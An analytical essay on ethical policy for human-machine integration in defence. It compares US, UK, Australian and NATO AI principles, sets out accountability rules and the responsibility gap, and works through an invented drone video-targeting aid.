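# Ethical policy for human-machine integration in defence: principles, review and practice

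## What human-machine integration means in defence, and what an ethical policy governs

Human-machine integration in defence is any arrangement in which a person and a machine perform a military task together. The machine may be software that advises a staff officer, a robot that drives ahead of an infantry squad, a weapon that finds its own target, or a device that a soldier wears or has implanted. Armed forces and defence ministries write ethical policies that set rules, beyond what the law requires, on how their people may develop and use these systems.

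"Human-machine integration" is a loose term. The US Army uses it more narrowly, and Young and Winstead (2025), in *Human-Machine Integration*, use it to mean formations that combine soldiers with robotic and autonomous vehicles. A contributor to the US Army's Protection Professional Bulletin found "human" and "machine" easy to define but struggled to define "integration", which has many meanings in fields from psychology to software. For ethics, a wider meaning that includes software advisers is more useful, because they raise the same concerns as armed robots about who answers for mistakes and who understands what the machine is doing.

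### Four forms of integration

A decision-support system recommends, ranks or predicts, and leaves the formal decision to a person. The Maven Smart System is a prominent American example. In *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande describe it as software built for intelligence and targeting. In March 2026 the US Deputy Secretary of Defense made it a programme of record.

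Maven is large and much of it is secret, so a small invented system, here called the video aid, makes a better worked example. The aid takes in only live video from a drone's camera. It gives each vehicle a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the vehicle resembles the military vehicles in the training data. If the score is above a set threshold, the aid flags the vehicle by drawing a box around it and adding a label, such as "armoured vehicle". An operator reviews each flag and accepts or rejects it. Accepted flags go to a commander, who weighs them against other information and decides whether to attack. The aid cannot aim or fire weapons. The video does not show who is in the vehicle, and a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that an attack would be lawful.

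Teaming begins where a machine can act on a goal by itself and shares the tasks with people. The UK Ministry of Defence, in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), distinguishes an autonomous system, which takes a high-level goal from a person and chooses its own course of action, from an automated one, which only performs pre-programmed actions. The US Army's first robotics platoon, as Young and Winstead describe it, had eighteen infantry soldiers: a headquarters of four, an air section of five with reconnaissance and armed drones, and a ground section of nine with four-legged scouting robots and robot vehicles that carried machine guns. The robots were meant to meet the enemy first, but this division of labour broke down because soldiers in the lead rifle platoon often opened fire before the ground robots could absorb that first contact. Operators also steered many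 of the machines remotely or gave them waypoints to follow, so by the British test much of the platoon looks closer to remote control than to teaming.

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) gives the example of a ship under attack from hypersonic weapons, whose defences may need to detect the threat and open fire too quickly for a person to approve each shot. CSIS judges that no country has yet fielded a drone that can plan its own route, find a target and strike it without a link to an operator, and that Russia's V2U comes closest.

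Worn and implanted devices join the machine to the soldier's body. One worn device is an augmented-reality headset that lays map symbols over a soldier's view. In Air University's *Human-Machine Teaming and the Human-Technology Interface*, US Army staff treat augmented reality and wearables as part of a move away from simple physical handling of equipment. Unlike a worn device, an implant, such as an electrode that reads nerve signals, cannot be taken off at the end of a shift. The main British, American and Australian policies deal with AI or with weapons, and none has a chapter on devices like these.

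### Where the person stands

The person in any of these arrangements usually has one of three roles. They may approve each action before it happens, which military writers call being "in the loop". They may supervise the machine as it acts, with the power to stop it ("on the loop"). Or they may only set goals and limits beforehand, such as an area, a period and a type of target, and then leave the machine to work.

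In *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since 2025) defines three terms for weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets by itself once activated. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can intervene and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

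These terms do not correspond exactly to the three positions. Homing missiles that lock on to a target after launch can still count as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics maximise the chance that only the chosen targets come within the seeker's view. A person has approved the target but may have no control over what the missile does next. A "selected" target must also be specific, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks rather than any tank of a given model.

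One system can move between the positions within hours. A ship's crew might approve each shot at a lone aircraft, then switch to automatic fire under supervision when a dozen missiles arrive together. Jamming can also force a move. According to CSIS, most drones now depend on a continuous radio link to an operator, and they drift off course or crash when they lose it. A more autonomous drone would continue pursuing the goals it already had, and its operator would move from approving to goal-setting without choosing to.

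An operator's role can also drift without any switch between modes. If the video aid's operator gets three hundred flags a shift and has four seconds for each, that person formally approves every flag but is barely supervising. The UK Ministry of Defence requires an impact analysis for every mode and every level of autonomy a system has. That should catch a switch between modes, but it could easily miss this drift.

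No single form of human involvement is right for every use. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a paper from NATO's science and technology organisation, gives reasons for involving people, including performance, resilience, safety, legality and an organisation's ethical commitments, and their weight varies by use. British policy accepts either live supervision of a weapon or limits set in advance as human involvement. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025) leaves the choice to the Accountable Officer, the named official accountable for a system at the current stage of its life cycle.

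### Why the definitions matter

The rules that apply to a system depend on what it is called, and people disagree about the terms. According to the US Congressional Research Service (2026), international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* adds that writers routinely conflate semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and lethal autonomous systems.

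States have wide latitude in defining "autonomous weapon", as the British case shows. The Ministry of Defence once defined the term in part as a system "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction". It is hard to think of an existing weapon that meets this standard. In 2018 the ministry adopted a more flexible approach. In *Shifting definitions* (2018), the campaign group Article 36, named after the treaty article on weapons reviews, welcomed the change and attributed it largely to pressure from civil society and a House of Lords committee.

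CSIS now wants to widen the American definition of an autonomous weapon. It argues that the decision to strike is increasingly made in the software that fuses sensor feeds and assigns targets, while officials still picture a drone or a missile when they hear the term. It proposes that the definition cover any "agent", in a munition or running as software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The Just Security article is more conservative and asks only for tighter definitions.

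The US directive on autonomy in weapons excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapon systems, so the video aid seems to fall outside it when used on a plain surveillance drone. The same code built into an armed drone becomes part of a semi-autonomous weapon, since cueing targets to an operator is one of the functions the definition covers. Britain's AI directive clearly covers the aid, because the ministry names object recognition in surveillance as an example of what it applies to. CSIS's proposed wording would not bring the surveillance aid under the US directive, because an operator and a commander still have to act after the aid flags a target and before anyone fires. The CSIS paper also has a looser version, which it does not distinguish from the first although the two are quite different proposals. That version covers any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, so it probably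 would bring the aid under the directive.

### What policy adds to law

Several kinds of rule apply to the crew using the video aid. Law comes from treaties, statutes and custom, and a ministry cannot waive it. The law of war, for example, forbids a deliberate attack on a civilian truck even if the software flags it. Ethical policy consists of the organisation's own rules for developing and using the system. Doctrine is how troops are taught to fight, including how a drone crew reports a flagged vehicle to the commander. Rules of engagement are orders on when troops may use force in a particular operation, such as whether crews may strike vehicles north of a certain river tonight.

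The US Department of Defense treats most of these separately. It requires people who operate such weapons to follow the law of war, treaties, weapon safety rules and rules of engagement. A separate requirement is that any AI in the weapon be consistent with the department's ethical principles. Armed forces also publish concept papers, which are easy to mistake for policy. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Human-Machine Teaming (JCN 1/18)*, from 2018, explores how robots and AI might change conflict, but it does not have the force of a directive.

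An ethical policy adds to the law and cannot loosen it. The British principles, in the ministry's words, "do not affect or supersede existing legal obligations". Policies can settle questions that the law leaves open. For example, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. It does not specify which official must sign off, what test results are sufficient, or who should be told the outcome.

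The UK ministry specifies all three. Riskier systems need more senior approval, up to ministers in exceptional cases. Confidence in a system must match the reliance people place on it, so a commander who relies heavily on the video aid needs better evidence than one who treats it as a hint. Anything produced with AI must carry a statement to that effect, so a target report that the aid helped to produce would need one. In Australia, an Accountable Officer must tell the next Accountable Officer about a system's risks, limits and controls before handing it over.

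For decision aids, this may be most of the protection there is, because the treaty duty covers a new "weapon, means or method of warfare", and it is debatable whether software that only flags vehicles is any of those.

Policies are less strict than law, though. In the British directive, "must" marks a compulsory requirement and "should" marks good practice. Even the compulsory requirements allow some flexibility. In its covering note, the ministry calls the directive "the aiming point or ideal end state" and tells teams that cannot yet comply to understand the risk and plan a route to compliance. There is also no list of banned systems. The ministry holds that compliance depends on how a system does something, not on what it does. The one firm exception is that it rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without human involvement suited to the context.

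Policies are also easier to change than statutes, because the department can rewrite its own directives but not a law. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the department 90 days to update its directive on autonomy in weapons and required a review every year after that. Just Security still described the update as pending in July. Also in June, O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force.

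### The main documents by date

- **November 2012:** the US Department of Defense issues Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems.
- **February 2020:** the US Secretary of Defense adopts five ethical principles for AI.
- **2021:** NATO adopts its principles of responsible use for AI in defence.
- **June 2022:** the UK Ministry of Defence publishes *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, with five principles of its own.
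- **January 2023:** the US Department of Defense reissues Directive 3000.09.
- **November 2024:** the UK ministry issues JSP 936 (a Joint Service Publication), the directive that turns its principles into requirements.
- **March 2026:** Australia's Department of Defence releases its policy settings, which carry a 2025 copyright date.

The United States had rules for autonomous weapons more than seven years before it had principles for AI in general. Britain started with principles and took over two years to follow them with a directive.

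### The parts of a complete policy

A policy that covered every form of integration would need eight working parts:

1. **Principles:** short statements of what the organisation values, which somebody then has to turn into requirements.
2. **Responsible people:** a named official who answers for the system, and a record each time that duty changes hands.
3. **Ethical risk assessment:** an estimate of who the system could harm, how badly and how probably. The result fixes who must approve it.
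4. **Weapons review:** lawyers check that a weapon is lawful, and for some autonomous weapons senior officials must also agree to build and field it.
5. **Testing:** evidence that the system works in the conditions it will meet, plus a way to withdraw it when it fails. A video aid trained on desert footage may do badly in snow.
6. **Human control:** the time, information, training and authority an operator needs to reject a flag.
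7. **Protection of personnel:** consent, health care and removal for people who wear or carry devices.
8. **Supplier terms:** what the company behind the software must disclose, and whose limits on its use apply.

The published policies cover these parts unevenly. Australia's is eleven pages long and is based on three duties: obey the law, follow the principles, and make safeguards stricter where the risk is greater. The US directive covers testing and senior approval in detail but does not set terms for suppliers. JSP 936 comes closest to covering them all, with chapters on governance, human-AI teams and suppliers, but it is a directive about AI, so an implant without AI would fall outside its scope.

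## The principles, and how they are turned into requirements

Britain, the United States and Australia each have five principles, NATO has six, and every set fits on a page. Writing the principles is easier than turning them into requirements that a project team can pass or fail.

### Four sets of principles

| Concern | UK (2022) | US (2020) | NATO (2021) | Australia (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
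| People answer for the system | Responsibility | Responsible | Responsibility and accountability | Accountable |
| People can understand it | Understanding | Traceable | Explainability and traceability | Explainable |
| It does not treat people unfairly | Bias and harm mitigation | Equitable | Bias mitigation | Bias and harm mitigation |
| It works, and resists attack | Reliability | Reliable | Reliability | Reliable and secure |
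| People can stop it | No separate principle | Governable | Governability | No separate principle |
| Teams weigh its effects on people | Human-centricity | No separate principle | No separate principle | Human-centric |
| It is lawful | Outside the list | Outside the list | Lawfulness | Outside the list |

NATO's list is close to the American one, with lawfulness added. The other three lists treat the law as a separate obligation. Because teams have to balance principles against each other, keeping the law separate prevents them from wrongly balancing legality against reliability.

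Britain and Australia have a principle about effects on people that the other two lack. The UK Ministry of Defence tells teams to identify everyone a system affects, including the targets of military action. Teams then consider the effects on each group, using a list from the ministry's human security policy that ranges from physical harm and health to food, culture and access to information. (The directive says there are seven factors but lists eight.) For the video aid, the people affected would include farmers whose tractors look like armoured vehicles from above.

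The United States and NATO have a principle of governability, which requires that people be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off. Britain has no such principle, but its AI directive, JSP 936, requires teams to take a misbehaving system out of use. Australia's nearest equivalent is the phrase "provisions for the risk of failure", which appears under reliability.

The American principle on bias calls for deliberate steps to minimise it. The British principle also covers harm, and it continues to apply as systems "learn, change or are redeployed". A unit that moved the video aid to a country with different lorries would therefore have to check it again for bias and harm.

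The four sets differ most on understanding. The American principle is mainly about staff who know the technology, and about methods and data sources that an auditor can check. The British one also requires designers to build in ways of understanding the system's outputs. The Australian Department of Defence wants the relationship between inputs and outputs to be traceable, which, read literally, is a very demanding test for a neural network.

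### Are the American principles still in force?

The department's principles formally remain in force. The best recent evidence is *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit published in October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office, the watchdog of the US Congress. It traces the principles from their adoption to their reaffirmation in May 2021 and a 2022 plan with 64 lines of work, and it describes "Responsible AI" in the present tense as the department's way of implementing them. The department's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons also relies on them.

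The policy around the five principles has changed. In the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), dated 9 January, Secretary Pete Hegseth told senior leaders that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". The memo does not mention the principles. Under a heading about "clarifying" Responsible AI, Hegseth rejects models with ideological tuning and models whose usage policies limit lawful military applications. The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which runs AI policy for the department, must bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memo. In September 2025, CDAO still promised on its *Responsible AI* page that the department would not develop or deploy AI that was out of line with the principles.

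In the strategy, Hegseth's list of "blockers" that the department must remove covers data sharing, permission to run software on military networks, testing and certification, contracting, hiring, and "other policies" that slow things down. The list does not name ethics. Defense One (2026) read the strategy as counting responsible AI and ethics among the blockers, which goes further than the text, although ethics could fall under "other policies".

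The memo also sets up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not in statute. This part is less noticed but may matter more. The 2020 principles are departmental policy, so the board could presumably waive requirements that rest on them alone.

Courtney (2026) explains in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that Congress, in section 1533 of the defence act signed in December 2025, ordered the department to set up a team to assess AI models. The team's framework must include "principles for the ethical use of AI". On Courtney's account, the act does not specify the 2020 principles, so the department could probably comply with a different list.

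June's presidential memo on AI in national security revoked certain restrictions from the Biden administration, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. The principles date from Donald Trump's first term, so the revocation does not obviously affect them.

It is unclear whether anyone has time to apply the principles. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reports that the office overseeing responsible use had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. The department had 378 reported uses of AI that month. The armed services and agencies do most of the implementation, including checking systems, but the office's three staff are also supposed to support them.

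### From a principle to a requirement

The British principle of understanding says that relevant individuals must "appropriately" understand AI systems and their outputs. Nobody can test a video aid against that sentence. Turning it into a requirement takes five steps:

1. Define the principle for this particular use.
2. Turn the definition into questions.
3. Name the evidence that would answer them.
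4. Set a threshold that the evidence must reach.
5. Name an owner.

JSP 936 helps a lot with the first step. Teams must identify each group that deals with the system, look at what that group does with it, and work out how much understanding the job requires. The ministry accepts that "not everyone will need to know every aspect" of an AI system. For the video aid, the result might look like this:

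| Group | What they need to understand | What they can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The score measures resemblance to the training vehicles; which conditions produce false flags; how to reject one | How the network calculates the score |
| Commander | A flag does not show who is in the vehicle; how often operators accept false flags | Scores for single video frames |
| Legal adviser | What the camera cannot show; what records the crew keeps | The network's design |
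| Engineers | The training data, known failures, and changes between versions | The plan for tonight's operation |
| Staff who receive the target report | AI helped to produce it, and which other sources support it | How to operate the aid |

The operator's row is the most important, so the next steps follow that one.

Can the operator say what a score of 0.9 does and does not mean? Can they tell when the aid is outside its operating conditions, for example because it has started to snow? What else do they look at before accepting a flag? The last question comes from JSP 936, which advises teams to identify what other sources of information are available to an operator advised by an AI system, so that the teams can judge how much influence the AI has. If the video aid's operator has no other source, even understanding the score perfectly will not help much.

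**Evidence.** A training certificate shows only that someone attended a course. A better test gives operators recorded video with a mix of false and genuine flags and counts how many of each they reject. The genuine flags are included because an operator could otherwise get full marks by rejecting everything. The supplier should also provide a model card, a short standard document on what a model learned from and where it fails. If a supplier has good reasons to keep its training data secret, the ministry wants teams to find another way to understand the model well enough. An independent trial of the aid's failures would be an obvious option here.

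The team has to choose a numerical threshold for understanding because JSP 936 does not give one. Suppose operators must reject at least nine of ten false flags to pass. If each flag is an independent trial, an operator who rejects a share p of false flags passes with probability 10p⁹(1−p) + p¹⁰. An operator who rejects 90% of false flags therefore passes about 74% of the time, and one who rejects 70% passes about 15% of the time. With forty false flags and a pass mark of 34, the first operator passes about 90% of the time and the second about 2%.

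The longer test is clearly better, and it still takes less than half an hour, with forty false flags mixed among 120 genuine ones at ten seconds each. But the statistics can't determine whether 90% is good enough. Somebody has to decide that, based on what happens after a false flag gets through.

The unit's training officer could be responsible for running the test and keeping the results, and the supplier for maintaining the model card. Above them, JSP 936 makes a senior officer in each organisation answerable for the ethical assurance of its AI projects.

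With invented numbers, the finished requirement might read: "Operators may use the video aid only if, in the past six months and on the current version, they have rejected at least 34 of 40 false flags and no more than 12 of 120 genuine ones. The training officer keeps the record and stands down anyone who fails." An inspector can check that in an afternoon. A real team would have to defend its own numbers.

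### Tools for the conversion

The fullest public attempt at a general method is Australian. Devitt, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, report on a workshop in Canberra in 2019 that brought together 104 people from 45 organisations. Participants posted short claims about what military AI ought or ought not to do, attached evidence for and against them, and voted. The organisers encouraged radical claims and even claims that the person posting did not believe. They then sorted the results into twenty topics under five "facets", which are broad areas of inquiry with a question attached:

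- **Responsibility:** who is responsible for the AI?
- **Governance:** how do people control it?
- **Trust:** how can people trust it?
- **Law:** how can people use it lawfully?
- **Traceability:** how do people record what it does?

These are questions, rather than statements like those in the official policies, because the organisers chose not to write another set of principles. Participants had noticed that existing sets could contradict each other.

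Three tools help project teams apply the facets. The first is a checklist, in which the team describes the military context, the decisions that the AI supports, how the AI fits with its human operators, and which ethical framework the team is using. The checklist also calls for subject experts and suitable testing.

The second tool is a risk matrix with a row for each project activity. For the video aid, one row might be "test whether operators spot false flags", listed under traceability and its topic of explainability. In each row, the team records the risk of not doing the activity, the specific actions, a timeline, the intended outcome, the responsible party and the current status.

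The third tool, the Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan, is for larger programmes whose ethical risk is above a set threshold. The contractor uses it to explain to the department how it intends to meet the contract's legal and ethical requirements. The department can use the plan in its own preparations, including for weapons reviews.

The matrix covers most of the five steps, and its column for a responsible party is a strength. But it has no column for a pass mark, so a team could write "operators understand the aid" as the outcome and later mark it complete. The risk column also covers risk to the project's objectives rather than risk to people on the ground. If a project's only objective is to find more vehicles faster, wrongly flagging tractors may barely count as a risk.

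The Method also has little official weight. Devitt and colleagues describe it as the outcome of one workshop and not the department's position, and its three tools were still under internal review when they published the Method. The policy settings that Australia released in 2026 contain five principles, which the department says it based on the civilian government's policy and ethics framework. The policy settings do not include the Method in their list of related documents.

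The Method's discussion of explainability gives a good reason for the British rule about roles. Participants looked at the Boeing 737 Max, whose automatic flight control software caused crashes that killed hundreds of civilians. According to the Method, both the operators and the testing authorities had too little information about that software. Boeing's engineers could have satisfied a policy requiring only that "relevant individuals" understand the aircraft. A table with separate rows for pilots and testers would have made their lack of information much harder to miss.

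The UK ministry instead arranges its tools by stage of the life cycle. From 2024 it gave its teams a template for model cards, a framework for managing ethical risk, a collection of case studies, and a set of assurance questions for each stage from planning onwards. It calls these "minimum viable products" and planned to try them on live projects before making them part of JSP 936. The advantage over a single checklist is that teams face the question about false flags again when the aid is in service and the supplier ships a new version. However, the ministry circulated the tools internally, so outsiders can't easily judge how demanding the questions are.

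GAO asked ten parts of the US Department of Defense about one AI project each. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), four answered that none of their project's requirements matched the department's tenets for Responsible AI. The sample was small and GAO selected it, so 40% is not an estimate for the whole department. Some of the four may also have had sensible safety requirements under another name. But the answers came six years after the department adopted its principles, and the projects were not trivial. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, notes that the survey included target recognition, which is what the video aid does.

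### Are the principles too vague to decide anything?

Critics say that the principles are too general to settle real cases. An article carried by The Republic of Agora (2025) calls the five American qualities worthy but "far from enough". It argues that commanders who rely on AI for sensitive uses need predictions of its effects that deserve high confidence, and that a list of qualities can't provide them. It adds that individual programmes sometimes have excellent measures, but that these don't solve problems that cut across programmes.

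The wording supports the critics. The American text calls for people to "exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care", according to the Associated Press' *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020). One unit might give its operators four seconds for each flag and another two minutes. Both could call their level of care appropriate, and the principle provides no way to tell which of them was wrong.

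In *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence* (2024), Alexander Blanchard, Christopher Thomas and Mariarosaria Taddeo argue that defence organisations have jumped from principles to practical guidance without working out what the principles require. This, they say, leaves ethical choices hidden in decisions that look technical. They identify five such choices: which model of the AI life cycle to use, which stakeholders to involve, what accountability is meant to achieve, what to audit, and how to provide transparency and traceability.

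The video aid shows how much can depend on these decisions. If the team's life cycle ends at delivery, nobody retests operators after an update. If its stakeholders are the operator, the commander and the supplier, nobody represents the people the drone films. An audit that checks only paperwork will pass a unit whose operators accept everything the aid tells them. In a project plan, none of these looks like an ethical decision, and a fairly junior person could make any of them.

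In a companion paper, *From AI Ethics Principles to Practices* (2024), Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas propose an independent ethics board with members from several groups. The board would choose a model of the life cycle, derive requirements for each stage from the principles, and set criteria for balancing the principles in a given context.

The UK ministry replies that it intends teams to use judgment in weighing the principles. JSP 936 tells them that they will almost always have to balance the principles against one another, and that what counts as good will differ from one use to the next. This approach has considerable merit, because the same five principles apply to software that helps the personnel department and to software that marks vehicles for attack, and any rule precise enough to decide the second case would be absurd in the first. The critics and the ministry therefore agree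 that somebody must interpret the principles, but they disagree about who should do it. The ministry mostly leaves it to the project team and the officials above it, while Taddeo and her co-authors want people with some independence from the project.

### A test case: explainability against accuracy

Suppose the supplier offers two versions of the video aid. The plain version shows which features led it to flag a vehicle, such as a turret or tracks. The opaque version is more accurate but gives only a score. A trial runs both on video of 1,000 vehicles, 100 of them military. All the figures are invented.

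| | Plain version | Opaque version |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles flagged (of 100) | 80 | 92 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged (of 900) | 45 | 27 |
| Civilian flags that operators then accept | 9 | 15 |

The opaque software does better on both measures of the software alone. But its operators can't see why it flagged a vehicle, so they catch fewer of its mistakes, and more civilian vehicles reach the commander as possible targets. If operators accept all the genuine flags, the opaque version finds twelve more military vehicles but also passes on six more civilian ones.

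The bare principles don't settle this. Reliability seems to favour the opaque version and understanding the other, and no department ranks the two. The more detailed texts give some guidance. The UK ministry concedes that it may be impossible to explain how a machine-learning system reached an individual decision. It cares more about how well the system performs, so it emphasises testing. That would allow the opaque version if the test results were good enough. The American principle could allow it too, since an auditor can check methods and data without an explanation for every flag. Australia's wording supports it least, because a bare score does little to make the relationship between inputs and outputs traceable.

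The British answer is more definite than the critics suggest, but it depends on what the team counts as the system. If the team tests the software alone, the opaque version performs much better and the conflict is hidden, whereas testing the software and the operator together reveals the six extra civilian vehicles. Blanchard and his co-authors warn about choices like this, which look technical. For a policy on human-machine integration, the second test is surely the right one, since a flag has no effect until a person accepts it.

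Explanations do not always help. Devitt and colleagues point out that some explanations make people less sceptical and increase automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine against other evidence. A neat label reading "turret detected" might persuade an operator who would otherwise have looked again, and the plain version could then do worse on all three rows.

Accurate information does not guarantee a correct decision either. The Method cites the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's computer readouts were consistent with a civilian flight, yet several of the crew remembered identifying the aircraft as an F-14 fighter, and they reported it descending when it was climbing. The ship was fighting speedboats at the time, and the captain believed that a coordinated attack was under way.

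The objection that the principles are vague is correct, but it is weaker against a policy that properly converts them into requirements. A trial with operators can supply the twelve and the six, but it can't settle whether the exchange is acceptable. That judgment is separate from legal proportionality, which a commander has to assess for each attack. JSP 936 requires senior leaders to keep evidence of their decisions on ethical risk and to make sure that someone identifies and manages trade-offs with military effectiveness. It would be stronger if it also required teams to record how they balanced one principle against another, with the figures and the name of the person who decided. Without that record, anyone who later asks why the unit chose the opaque version couldn't tell whether the choice was considered or made by default.

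## Assigning human responsibility

A record of who chose the opaque version of the video aid identifies the person behind one decision. When the aid flags a farmer's tractor on a real mission, the result also depends on the people who picked the training footage, accepted the trial results, trained the operator and let the crew fly in snow. Britain and Australia both publish rules for making named people responsible for such decisions. Britain appoints a senior officer to oversee how an organisation governs all its AI, while Australia names one official who answers for a particular system at each stage of its life.

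### The British chain

In its 2022 AI strategy, the UK Ministry of Defence wrote that there is "no single overall owner for AI in Defence". The closest equivalent is the department's accounting officer, whose accountability is mainly for money. The ministry describes the officer as personally accountable to Parliament for the use of defence resources, and as delegating authority to senior colleagues.

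Lower in the hierarchy, each AI project has a senior responsible owner (SRO) who answers for it. Under JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's AI directive, the SRO of a "medium or high risk" project must tell the organisation's Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO) about it. The directive's rating scale runs from minor to critical and has no "medium", so SROs have to guess at which rating this duty begins.

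The RAISO must make sure that every AI project in the organisation has proper ethical assurance. Seventeen organisations have nominated one, including the Army and the UK Hydrographic Office. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), RAISOs do not develop, test or certify systems, and they are not responsible for deploying them. If the video aid mistakenly flags a tractor, the Army's RAISO is responsible for whether the Army had a working process for catching such errors, while someone else is responsible for the error itself.

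Large projects and ethically risky ones should also have an ethics manager and some form of independent ethics assurance, although neither is mandatory. The project's safety or quality manager may serve as ethics manager if they are competent and independent enough. Combining the roles is a sensible way to save resources, but it could weaken that independence if the SRO also writes the manager's annual appraisal.

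Once a year, each organisation's executive board must send a statement of AI ethical assurance, with evidence that an auditor can check, to the Second Permanent Under Secretary, one of the department's most senior civil servants. Because the statement covers a whole organisation, it gives little information about any one system. For example, the Army's board could truthfully report sound processes in a year when the video aid performed badly.

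The person who answers for the aid in use may not hold any of these posts. Under a separate ministry requirement, the project must set out where people exercise control and who is ultimately accountable in every agreed context of use, and must review this if the context changes. The people who govern the project must also name someone responsible for each factor that contributes to the outcome, such as the correctness of the training data. The ministry does not specify which posts should carry these responsibilities, because its organisations develop, buy and use AI in such different ways.

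### The Australian Accountable Officer

The Australian Department of Defence has a simpler scheme, with one Accountable Officer at a time. The Accountable Officer changes when the aid moves from acquisition into service, and the department requires a written record of the transfer. Accountable Officers may delegate authority down the chain of command, also in writing, but they stay accountable for what their delegates do with it.

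Officials remain accountable for their own decisions and contributions after they hand over to a successor, so one who approved the aid without any footage of snow would still answer for that years later.

The Australian scheme makes it easier to identify who is responsible, but it has no ethics manager or annual statement. The department's examples of Accountable Officers are capability managers, capability sponsors and design authorities, so the person accountable for a fielded aid could be far removed from the drone crew.

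### Following the video aid

Suppose a company develops the aid, a procurement team buys it, and a drone unit uses it. Neither department specifies the exact posts, so some of the posts named below are guesses.

| Stage | Who might answer in Britain | Who might answer in Australia | For what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | The project's SRO, with the company answering to the SRO under its contract | Design authority | Training data, choice of version, known failures |
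| Acquisition | The SRO; the procurement organisation's RAISO for the process | Capability sponsor | Whether the trials support the intended use |
| Use | The unit's commanding officer; the Army's RAISO for the process | Capability manager, who delegates to the commanding officer | Training, staying within the operating conditions, acting on errors |

At the first handover, from company to procurement team, the company has no RAISO, so the handover has to rely on documents. Whittaker, in *AI and Defence*, a law firm's summary of the ministry's handbook for AI practitioners, notes that the ministry does not expect suppliers to appoint one. The handbook has templates for model cards and for system cards, which describe the whole system containing a model. Before anyone reuses an existing model, the British "risk owner" must have enough information about its assumptions, known errors and operating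 conditions to understand the risk.

Both departments regulate the second handover, from procurement team to unit, most directly. In Britain, the outgoing RAISO must check that the receiving organisation has proper accountability mechanisms, and the incoming RAISO must "understand and accept the risk". The clause does not require a written record, although senior leaders have a general duty to keep evidence of their risk decisions. The Australian department requires a document, and the outgoing officer must also explain the control model, meaning how the user and the machine interact and how a person stays in control.

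These handovers will probably become more frequent. According to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, the British ministry has sent software and AI through a three-month procurement lane since April 2026, compared with a previous average of 6.5 years. An SRO with three months has much less time to find out how the aid performs in snow.

Suppose the company warns in its model card that false flags rise sharply over snow. The SRO accepts the aid for snow-free conditions only, and a unit takes delivery in June. In November that unit lends it to another in the mountains. An operator there accepts a flag on a tractor, the commander orders a strike, and two farmers die.

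The company disclosed the problem and the SRO set a limit. The Army's RAISO had a process for transfers between organisations, but nobody applied it to a loan between two Army units. The second unit's commanding officer signed for the equipment, and the operator had never seen the model card. British rules cover this case, since snow is a change of context, so somebody should have re-examined who was in control. But if nobody did, most of these people have a decent excuse, and the operator was the last person to use the aid.

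### The responsibility gap

Philosophers had worked on this problem for well over a decade before either department wrote its rules. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) starts from the premise that a person is responsible for an action only if they know the particular facts around it and can freely choose among suitable alternatives.

With ordinary machines, the operating manual shares out responsibility. It tells the operator what the machine will do, and by using it as described the operator takes control and accepts responsibility. If you burn your house down with a candle, that is your fault, but if the candle explodes, it is the manufacturer's. A machine that learns breaks this arrangement because no manual can list what it will do. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to a building's traffic and strands an executive on the 34th floor. The manufacturer could not have predicted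 it, and nobody in the building chose it. The argument runs as follows:

1. People are responsible only for what they can know about and control.
2. Neither the maker nor the operator of a learning machine can predict or control some of its actions.
3. So neither of them is justly responsible for those actions.

On this view, adding a human supervisor does not help much. Matthias discusses software used to look for cancer cells in places that have no pathologist. If an expert could check every machine, nobody would need the machines. The same applies to the video aid, which a unit buys because its people cannot watch all of its video.

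The strongest version of the argument does not apply to the aid, since it does not learn in service and changes only when the company releases a new version. But the aid is a neural network, so people can find out what it has learned only by testing it, which gives error rates. Matthias dismisses error rates in a footnote, arguing that a statistic about how well most lifts perform does not guarantee against errors and so does not help answer the question of responsibility. The British ministry takes the opposite view and relies on test results to judge whether a system's overall risk is worth taking.

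The ministry is right about the person who decides to field the aid. We routinely hold people responsible for taking known risks, and an officer who accepts a 3% error rate is responsible for accepting it. The footnote's point applies more strongly to the operator, who has to judge one particular tractor, because the average error rate is little help in doing that.

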